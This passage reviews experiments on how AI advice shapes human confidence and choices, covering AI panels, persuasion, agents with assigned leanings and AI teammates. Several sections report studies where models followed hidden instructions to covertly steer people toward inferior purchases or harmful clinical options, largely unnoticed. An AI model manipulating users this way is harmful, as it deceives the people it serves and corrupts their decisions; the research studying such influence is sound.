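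Li and colleagues did not vary the AI's average confidence, and every participant worked with the AI, so people may have become more confident with practice alone. Some very confident participants did become less sure, but unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) randomly assigned some people to receive AI advice and others to work alone. Self-confidence increased more in those who received the advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 on questions where the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 where it was low. The difference is small, and the AI may have been more certain on questions that people also found easier.

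AI advice can also make people less confident when it contradicts an answer they already have. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player and predicted how much that player had given them. Participants then saw an estimate they believed came from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own prediction.

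Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it and kept their original answer. The older study *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) similarly found that, after a disagreement, people who switched to the AI's answer lost less confidence than people who kept their own.

Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at how well each person's confidence matched the accuracy of their predictions. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48% of those with low confidence moved toward the AI's estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Like the study by Li and colleagues, this one had no group without advice, so part of the fall in confidence may have come from being asked the same question twice. It also had no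 group that saw the same estimate labelled as a person's.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, which is often the best choice when they know too little. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments with 3,132 people on whether AI advice changes their willingness to decline. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they did not know. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

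In most of the experiments, participants with AI access could choose whether to see the AI's answer, but in the last one it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right answers without AI | Right answers with AI |
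|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI access, the share of "I don't know" answers fell most in experiment 1b, from 44% to 3%. Across the experiments that recorded accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27% to 9% when no money was at stake. In the third experiment without payment, wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%. People with AI access therefore gave more answers but fewer right ones, so some must have given up right answers they would have reached on their own.

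The researchers measured confidence only in the second experiment. When no money was at stake, average confidence without AI was 30 out of 100, close to the 28% of answers that were right. With AI, average confidence was 76, although only 10% of answers were right. When money was at stake, average confidence was 38 without AI and 74 with it.

Payment made people more careful but did not undo the effect. In the second experiment, participants with AI access consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.4 when it was not. With payment, they also gave more right answers in all three experiments that offered it, and said "I don't know" about 6 percentage points more often in two of them. Still, under the payment rule, participants in the third experiment would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions with AI access, compared with 3 cents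 without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. But higher confidence could explain the result without any change in that threshold. With equal gains and losses, people gain on average by answering if they are more than 50% sure, and average confidence with AI access was 74. Most of the participants' decisions to answer therefore made sense given how confident they were, but they were wrong to trust the AI so much on these questions.

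Because the AI was nearly always wrong, the experiments show clearly that people can follow bad advice without noticing, but not how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. In July 2026, the researchers tried the same questions on three newer models. All three failed the question about which car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the other five. Someone using one of those models might well have scored higher than the 27% that people scored alone.

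The choice of questions also makes it hard to call the participants unreasonable. They did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and anyone who had found that AI usually gets film trivia right had some reason to trust it. This weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that the participants' behaviour cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the tool was unreliable.

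It is also uncertain whether people trusted the answers because they came from an AI, since no group received the same wrong answers from a person or a web page. The researchers contrast their results with the usual finding that people give advice too little weight, but in the experiments behind that finding, people nearly always state their own estimate first. Participants here did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and many probably had none. People resist AI advice more when they answer first. Colombatto and Fleming's participants kept their own answer in 70% of disagreements, and participants with an AI adviser in Li and colleagues' experiment did so in about 40%.

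People also follow wrong AI advice on other kinds of questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* mentions Wharton research in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time and were more confident than people working without AI. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Students who saw misleading explanations were not reliably more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones.

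### Asking several AI systems

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, compared the effects of advice from one, three or five AIs on 348 people in Japan. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. For each of 50 cases, they answered, read the AIs' predictions and reasons, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

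In two of the tasks, people's final accuracy was higher with advice from three AIs than with advice from one, rising from 71% to 74% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating. The difference for reoffending was not significant. Advice from five AIs brought no further gain, and larger panels did not generally make people more likely to follow the AI majority.

What mattered more was whether the AIs agreed. The table shows what happened with three AIs when their majority contradicted the participant's first answer.

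| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2–1 majority | Kept a right answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI thus made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. Tsuchiya and Baba treat the strong response to unanimous panels as over-reliance, but whether people should have followed those panels depends on how independent the AIs were. If three AIs were each right 70% of the time and everyone's errors were independent, a unanimous panel that contradicted a participant would be right about 88% of the time, compared with only about 57% for a 2–1 majority against the participant. It would then be sensible to switch much more often when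 the panel was unanimous than when it was split.

The AIs were probably far from independent, because for each task the researchers took them from one larger model trained on a single set of 500 cases. When a unanimous panel disagreed with participants in the income task, they followed it 84% of the time but got the right answer only 57% of the time. If the panel had been right 88% of the time, following it that often should have given them the right answer about 76% of the time, even if they could not tell when it was wrong. Several commercial AI systems that learned from similar text, or that read the same mistaken note in a patient's file, could have the same problem.

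With five AIs, a 4–1 majority improved participants' accuracy in all three tasks, while a 3–2 majority made no significant difference. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the 3–2 result to confusion and information overload. Another possible reason is that five similar AIs split 3–2 mostly on hard cases, where even the majority is not much better than chance.

How much people relied on AI also depended on the task, although the AIs were equally accurate on all three tasks. When a single AI advised them, participants who disagreed with it switched to its answer 54% of the time on income, 43% on dating and 33% on reoffending. The researchers suggest that people felt more responsible for a decision about a defendant, and that they distrusted an algorithm's advice about romance.

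In a second study with 88 of the 348 participants, the researchers presented three AIs in a more human-like way, partly by changing their tone. This made the advice seem more useful in some tasks and increased participants' sense of agency. It did not increase pressure to conform on average, although individuals differed. This study also had no panel of real people for comparison. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, but more readily to robots when the answer was highly uncertain.

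## Trials in which an AI argues for one option

An AI system that argues for one option can change what people choose, often without their noticing. Randomised trials have found this among physicians, professional data analysts and laypeople choosing products. The trials are less clear about why people follow the AI's recommendation. They may have been convinced by the argument, trusted the source, or had no strong view and taken the easiest course.

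### Arguments and labels

People may adopt an AI's recommendation because its reasons persuade them or because they defer to the source, and their choice looks the same either way. An experimenter can separate the two by varying the reasons and the source one at a time. Suppose 30% of users choose an option without advice, 50% choose it when an AI recommends it without reasons, and 60% choose it when the AI also gives reasons. The bare recommendation then adds 20 percentage points and the reasons add another 10. Showing the same bare recommendation under a person's name would reveal how much of the 20 points depends on the label "AI".

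Even the last 10 points may not mean that users understood the reasons. Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations raised people's confidence in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. To test for understanding, researchers would also have to vary the quality of the arguments, because people who understand arguments should follow good ones more often than bad ones.

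Most of the trials below instead give everyone an AI adviser and vary which option it argues for. This design measures the adviser's total influence well, but it can't show how much of that influence comes from the label, the recommendation or the reasons.

On questions of judgment, labelling an adviser as an AI may even count slightly against it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that people at first preferred GPT-4's advice in 27% of ethical dilemmas, and in 47% once its quality was evident. When the researchers hid the source, the figure was 53.7%, so the label still lowered it by about 7 points. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, people rated advisers on personal and societal problems as less competent if they knew the advisers were AI systems, but the researchers found no evidence that they rated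 the recommendations worse. People who follow an AI on such questions are therefore probably responding more to its advice than to its label.

An AI can influence people's opinions without recommending an option or openly arguing for one. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people, some of whom wrote essays with an autocomplete tool that made biased suggestions. Those people's opinions on issues such as the death penalty and fracking moved toward the tool's bias without their noticing, and neither warning them beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards stopped the shift.

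### AI and human persuaders

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64% of the time when it had these facts. Without them, its persuasiveness did not differ reliably from that of people.

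Participants who thought they were debating an AI also moved further toward their opponent's view. That belief may have made them easier to persuade, but the researchers did not control what participants believed about their opponent. People who found an argument impressive may instead have concluded that an AI had written it.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) used questions with right answers, which makes their experiment more relevant to joint decisions. People took a quiz while chatting with a persuader, either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. Some persuaders argued for the right answer and others for a wrong one. In both cases, people followed the model more often than they followed human persuaders, so it raised scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones. A team with such an adviser gains or loses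 depending on how often the adviser is right, which the team can't judge from how convincing it sounds.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what made 19 language models persuasive in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training for persuasion and instructions on how to argue mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. If an AI makes twenty claims in ten minutes of a meeting, colleagues can check only a few, so they may take the number of claims as a sign of expertise and be swayed by it.

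The UK's AI Security Institute also found that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations (*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, 2026). Short chats between strangers lack much of what makes colleagues persuasive, such as a shared history and the chance to return to the subject later.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

An adviser can also have an aim that the user doesn't know about. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people, and the journal PNAS published the final version in September 2026. Each participant worked through three scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems, with one of three advisers built on GPT-4o:

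- The neutral adviser had instructions to help the user.
- The hidden-aim adviser had secret instructions to promote one particular inferior option. Its prompt promised 100 points for success, 50 if the user preferred another inferior option and 0 if the user preferred the best one.
- The third adviser had the same hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

Every scenario had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. In a choice between fitness trackers, for example, the best one met the user's needs and budget. Another was available only by pre-order and had few or no reviews, like a typical online scam. A third had needless features and cost too much, and the fourth was cheap at first but required a subscription. In the emotional scenarios, such as a fight with a close friend, the inferior options were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants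 rated all four options, talked with the adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

The table combines odds ratios from the 2025 version with helpfulness ratings from Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an account of the published paper. Each ratio compares the odds of rating the secretly promoted option above the best one with the same odds under the neutral adviser.

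| Adviser | Odds, purchases | Odds, emotional problems | Called helpful, purchases | Called helpful, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 5.2 times | 5.5 times | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 8.0 times | 5.7 times | 78.9% | 75.6% |

Odds 5.2 times as high mean that if 10% of people would prefer the bad option after talking to a neutral adviser, 37% would after talking to the adviser with a hidden aim. In the published paper, preferences shifted toward inferior options by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The tactics did not reliably add to the effect.

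Participants had rated the options before they heard any advice, which usually makes people harder to persuade. But they had little reason to defend those ratings, because the problems were hypothetical, the products had no brand names, and the choices had no consequences for them. The experiment had no human adviser, so it does not show that an AI is more dangerous than a salesperson on a secret commission.

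The helpfulness ratings matter more for teams. In the emotional scenarios, participants rated the adviser with a hidden aim almost exactly as helpful as the neutral one. Some mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked, but an organisation that relied on user satisfaction could easily miss the problem.

Experts working in their own field can be misled too. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave anonymised neurocritical care cases to 225 physicians who worked in that field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one that made it steer them toward the correct option and one that made it steer them toward a harmful option. A panel of experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful.

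The physicians made harmful choices in 2% of the targeted decisions with the helpful version and 49% with the adversarial one. Correct choices fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful choice with the adversarial version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

The physicians decided cases on a screen, with no patient at risk and no way to examine anyone or ask a colleague. The comparison was between two versions of the AI, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have decided alone. Still, they chose the harmful options about half the time, even though those options were mistakes by the standards of their own field.

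### An agent with assigned leanings

In ordinary work, an AI system is more likely to prefer one reasonable option over another than to have a harmful secret aim. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Three researchers tested this assumption in a trial published in October 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

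Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of an action. The participants spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, a programming agent. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms, and its board wanted to know whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The board's threshold for this decision was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

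Participants had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

| Decision | One option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison method | Compare farms' levels after adjusting for differences | Compare changes over time between the two groups |
| Farms the estimate covers | All members | Enrolled farms |
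| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about these instructions.

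On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50%, so it would be wrong to conclude that the agent settled 86% of the decisions. If participants chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, the agent's leaning raised the probability by 72 percentage points. That is the effect the researchers report:

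| Effect of the agent's leaning | Percentage points | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent's option on the four analytical decisions | +72 | < 0.001 |
| Abandoning a side the participant had already taken | +53 | < 0.001 |
| Making the recommendation the agent favoured | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Given the 53-point effect, they must have switched about 7% of the time when it agreed. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

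The direct effect on the final recommendation is uncertain. The estimate is 17 points (p = 0.069), which is compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of about 35 points. The agent could still have influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions, because those could determine it. Suppose large farms make up a fifth of the members but grow four-fifths of the crop, and the service raises productivity by 5% on large farms and 1% on small ones. The average gain is 4.2% if farms are weighted by production, which is above the board's threshold, but only 1.8% if they are weighted equally, which is well below it.

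In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was not one of the registered tests and included only 50 people, so the 82% figure is less reliable than the effect on the analytical decisions.

When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated points the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of them guessed that somebody had assigned the agent's preferences. Those who had followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else.

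Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which can let early results influence which tests are chosen. The late registration probably matters little for the 72-point effect, which is large and comes from a simple comparison, but it is another reason to be cautious about the weaker results.

The researchers also acknowledge that they told the agent to take sides, used a single task with synthetic data, and recruited people who knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of the participants had two years of experience or less in data analysis. An agent without such instructions might argue less one-sidedly, but it would still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

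### What is lost when neither option is wrong

None of the agent's options was wrong, so following it was not over-reliance. An analyst with no preference between two good methods loses nothing by taking the one her agent suggests, and she may gain a lot from using the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, states that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. Analysts without AI also took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, so the coin flips did not randomise who used AI. But if AI caused the gap of 49 percentage points in serious flaws, that would be a strong reason to use the agent, whichever options it favours.

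The trial also cannot separate the effects of persuasion, deference and convenience, because no participants received a recommendation without arguments or heard the same case from a person. A colleague who spoke first and argued for one method might have had the same effect, so the trial does not show that participants trusted the agent too much because it was an AI. Changing the agent's approach may also have meant extra work, since the agent was writing the code.

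The loss is clearer when several analysts use the same model. Suppose two analysts each choose the agent's option 86% of the time, and the agent favors the same options for both. They will agree on all four choices 33% of the time, compared with 6% for two people tossing coins. Analysts without AI also share habits from their training, so the real increase would be smaller. But readers take agreement between two teams as a sign that the result does not depend on arbitrary choices, and it is much weaker evidence of that if both teams took those choices from the same model. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of such false consensus, including in AI safety research.

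It is less clear whether analysts would pass their differing views on to their agents. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents assigned opposing beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data and tended to select final analyses that fitted those beliefs. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found almost no such effect. When the researchers gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief, each agent's average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, although human researchers' estimates shift with their views. The papers used different instructions and tasks, which may explain the conflicting results. If agents keep their own defaults whatever their users believe, people who disagree could still end up with the same analysis.

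The agent's preferences may also replace a choice that the organisation should have made. Whether to weight farms by production or equally depends partly on whether the cooperative cares more about total output or about its typical member. Both are defensible, but the board might have a strong opinion, and an analyst who never notices the choice will not ask for it.

People who read the analysis can no longer tell how many separate judgments support it. A manager may treat an analyst's signature as proof that the analyst checked the agent's judgment, when the analyst only repeated it.

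The figures of 77% and 15% are suggestive but weaker evidence that participants were unaware of the influence. There are only so many good reasons for choosing a standard method, so some overlap with the agent's points would occur anyway. Participants also had to justify their choices, not say where their ideas came from, and someone who accepts a colleague's argument may reasonably give it without mentioning the colleague. It is harder to explain the near-verbatim repetition, or why more than half called the recommendation mainly their own after coin flips had shaped so much of the analysis. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view first.

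### How expertise changes scrutiny

IT之家 also reports that none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably changed how far participants followed the agent. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed moderate differences. Expertise may also help less when neither option contains a mistake to find.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company to think aloud while working with an AI agent. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a real hiring assessment. The data did not record who had left, which was noted in the brief.

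If no one intervenes, the agent invents a substitute for the missing information and then predicts that substitute from the same data it used to create it. For example, it might label employees who work late and attend few meetings as "leavers", and then use their late hours and meeting attendance to predict who is a leaver. The model scores above 90% accuracy, but its predictions provide no information about who will leave. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work.

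Ma and colleagues classified eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on self-rated data-science skills and experience. Experts more often explored the data themselves, broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's choices. Four participants both steered the method by hand and gave critical guidance when reviewing the results, and all four were experts. Novices more often pasted in the whole task and approved what the agent returned.

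Experts averaged 51% on questions about what they had just built, compared with 22% for novices. Four of the seven experts who had got far enough could explain which variables their model used, but only one of ten novices could. Two experts noticed the circular prediction, and no novice did. The groups were small and scores varied widely within them, so a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Three of the eight experts scored zero. One had handed the work to several AI subagents and ran out of time to review the result.

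Careful participants also finished less. Those who understood their work well completed 30% of the required parts on average, while those who understood it poorly completed 76%. An expert data scientist with a perfect understanding score finished an eighth of the task. Two designers finished all of it, but they didn't realise that the data lacked the key information and could not explain their models. A manager who saw only the finished work might have preferred the designers'. The time limit probably made this trade-off worse, since job applicants had several days for the same assessment.

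This fits only partly with the physicians' results. The physicians also had mistakes to find, and experience did not clearly protect them. But their AI argued for the harmful option, whereas the mistake by the agent in the hiring task was not meant to mislead. All the physicians also worked in the relevant field, so their study compared more experienced specialists with less experienced ones, not specialists with novices.

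In the think-aloud study, participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it were more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how much they left to the agent. An organisation would therefore learn more about how closely its staff check AI output by watching them work than by asking them.

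## Experiments on teams with AI members

An AI assistant advises one decision-maker, whereas an AI teammate takes part in a group's discussion. In experiments, AI teammates improved decisions mainly when they supplied facts or answers that the people lacked. They also changed how people talked to each other, even when few people realised that a teammate was an AI. In teams made up only of language models, discussion often ends in a compromise between the expert's answer and the others', which can make the team perform worse than its best member.

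### An AI with all the facts or only some

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 215 students in 81 teams a hidden profile task about choosing an airline pilot. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the three rivals had four strengths and six weaknesses. The researchers divided these facts among three overlapping files. Each file listed three strengths and three weaknesses for Gamma but four strengths and two weaknesses for every rival, so anyone who read only one file had reason to prefer a rival.

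Some teams had three people with one file each. Others added "Alex", a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 that had all the facts. In the remaining teams, two people worked with a version of Alex that had only the third file. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team and said it had relevant information but didn't say how much. Teams talked face to face for up to 30 minutes, and those with Alex typed their questions to it on a laptop.

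| Team | Number of teams | Chose Gamma | Mentioned of the facts in all three files | Mentioned of the facts in only one file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25 | 28% | 58% | 39% |
| Three people and fully informed Alex | 28 | 68% | 82% | 79% |
| Two people and partly informed Alex | 28 | 29% | 86% | 58% |

Teams choosing at random would pick Gamma 25% of the time, so only the fully informed Alex clearly helped. It both listed the facts and recommended Gamma, and the experiment can't show which changed people's minds. The list seems to have mattered, since 18 of the 22 teams that got all of it from Alex chose Gamma, compared with one of the other six. But the teams decided what to ask, so those that got the full list may have been more thorough anyway.

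The partly informed Alex recommended a rival to Gamma, as most people would have done after reading one file. Teams questioned its answers more than the fully informed version's and followed its advice less often (41% of the time, compared with 79%). They were right to doubt the recommendation, but they needed the facts behind it and made poor use of them. Eight of these teams chose Gamma, and in each of them at least one person had preferred it before the discussion.

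Zercher and colleagues suggest that people distrusted facts that no other person could confirm. People did rate the partly informed Alex as slightly less trustworthy, at 3.2 out of 5 compared with 3.5. But a poor recommendation would also lower trust, so the cause is unclear. People also did not know that Alex had a file nobody else had read. Publicly announcing who knew what, as Stasser and colleagues did in their murder-mystery experiment, might have helped.

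### How people talk with an AI in the group

In Zercher and colleagues' experiment, the people on a team talked to one another more after the team consulted the AI. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), by Nia Nixon and colleagues, had less encouraging results. It compared 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI with 17 teams of three undergraduates. Each team had an 18-minute text discussion of a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, playing a peer called "Clever Lamarr".

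The AI talked more than anyone else, but its messages added the least new information. Students in teams with the AI responded less to one another than students in all-human teams did, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued students felt. These changes appeared almost immediately.

*A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) points out that the teams with and without an AI also differed in their number of human members. A student with one human teammate has fewer human messages to answer than a student with two, and measures calculated per student may not fully correct for this. The study also did not vary how much the AI talked, so its messages may have made students feel less valued, or they may have filled the silence in groups that were already getting on badly. The study had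 no strong measure of decision quality, so it is unknown whether the teams with an AI made worse decisions.

Two other studies make it more plausible that a talkative AI changes a team. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI that controlled one part of a shared task spoke more often and for longer than its human teammates, but the mixed teams communicated less overall than all-human teams. In *The New Social Image* (2026), people often saw a highly competent, proactive AI as boss-like and felt that it overshadowed the team's leader. They saw an equally competent but less proactive AI more as a teammate. Speaking uninvited may therefore threaten people's standing more than competence does.

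First impressions may not last, though. *Out of sync* (2026) followed groups that worked with an AI teammate for five weeks and found that people's views of the team's collaboration could improve even while they rated the AI's helpfulness low. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with professionals by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, found that AI can also have a positive effect on mood.

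People may also pick up an AI's way of talking and use it with each other. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had people answer customer complaints with ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to be either empathic or formal. Afterwards, each person discussed the work face to face with someone else. In these conversations, people used words specific to the AI more than the shared task alone would explain.

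In a second experiment, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant. The researchers again found that the AI affected people's shared language and what they paid attention to, even when people reported low trust in it. This is influence without deference, since people can adopt an AI's words without thinking that it knows best. The researchers also report that the effects held whether the assistant was helpful or not. That conclusion is less secure because the experiment used four versions of the assistant but had few teams. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports 20 teams and 69 people.

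### AI teammates that few people recognised

If people do not know that a teammate is an AI, its influence has to come from its behaviour rather than the label. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 905 people in 572 groups of three. Some groups were all human, and others secretly included one or two AI agents. Each agent was instructed either to encourage people and build consensus (supportive) or to question and disagree (contrarian). Each group spent ten minutes discussing one of three tasks by text: ranking items for survival in the cold, deciding whom a driverless car should protect, or inventing a film plot.

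Afterwards, people correctly identified 31% of the AI agents but also mistook 28% of their human teammates for AI, so their suspicions were hardly better than guesses. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result for 786 people. The two papers come from the same research group and use nearly the same design, so the second does not independently confirm the first. People in the second study relied on signs such as quick replies, fluent writing and a scripted tone, which were poor guides to who was an AI. A computer program could tell AI agents from humans very accurately using other features of the conversation.

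Psychological safety is the feeling that one can take risks and speak up without penalty. In groups with one contrarian AI agent, people's psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower than in all-human groups, enough to move an average person down to about the 25th percentile. Independent raters also scored these groups' discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. With one supportive agent, discussions scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than in all-human groups, but psychological safety did not reliably change.

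People in groups with one contrarian agent nevertheless learned more than those in all-human groups on the survival task, which had a right answer. Each person ranked the items alone before and after the discussion, and those with the contrarian agent improved by about 0.9 standard deviations more. On the dilemma and the film plot, neither kind of agent made a reliable difference to individual performance.

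Language models may know a good deal about survival exercises, but that knowledge alone does not seem to explain why people improved with a contrarian agent. A single supportive agent had the same knowledge and brought no reliable improvement, perhaps because an agent that agrees with everyone does not raise useful objections. The raters' scores are harder to interpret, because the discussions they judged included the contrarian agent's own messages. Still, a team that wants an AI devil's advocate may have to accept a less comfortable discussion to get a better answer.

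In the second study, people rated their trust in each teammate from 1 to 7. Supportive agents averaged 5.6, humans 5.5 and contrarian agents 4.9. The two kinds of agent were equally capable, but only the supportive ones earned as much trust as humans. A team that judges competence by pleasantness could easily favour the agent it learns less from.

### When discussion helps the stronger partner

A weak member can gain from a discussion by copying a strong one. Gaining is harder for the strong member, because she has to adopt the other's answer when her own is wrong without giving up her correct answers. Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, studied when such gains occur. People and language models answered medical questions alone, discussed them and answered again.

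| Who took part in the discussion | Best member before | Best member after |
|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 80.3% | 85.3% |
| One medical student and GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Two language models | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| Three language models | 82.5% | 78.5% |

In the mixed pairs, the model was the stronger partner in 26 of 30 cases, and the weaker partner's accuracy rose from 53% to 82%. When the two disagreed at first, the stronger partner adopted the other's answer 48% of the time if its confidence was low and 9% of the time if its confidence was high. The researchers measured a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often it gave the same answer.

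Sheffer and colleagues attribute the gains to what they call knowledge-certainty diversity. A pair has it if one partner tends to be right on the questions where the other is unsure. They measure it as the number of extra questions the stronger partner would get right by taking the other's answer at exactly the confidence levels where the other is more often right.

In the mixed pairs, the stronger partner had low confidence on 106 of the 561 questions analysed. It was right on 26 of these, and the weaker partner was right on 71. Taking the weaker partner's answer on all 106 would have added 45 right answers, or 8.0 percentage points over all the questions. The same calculation gives a gain of 2.9 points for the student trios, compared with their majority answer. It gives no gain for the models talking to each other because, although they differed in overall accuracy, the weaker one was not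 more accurate at any level of the stronger one's confidence.

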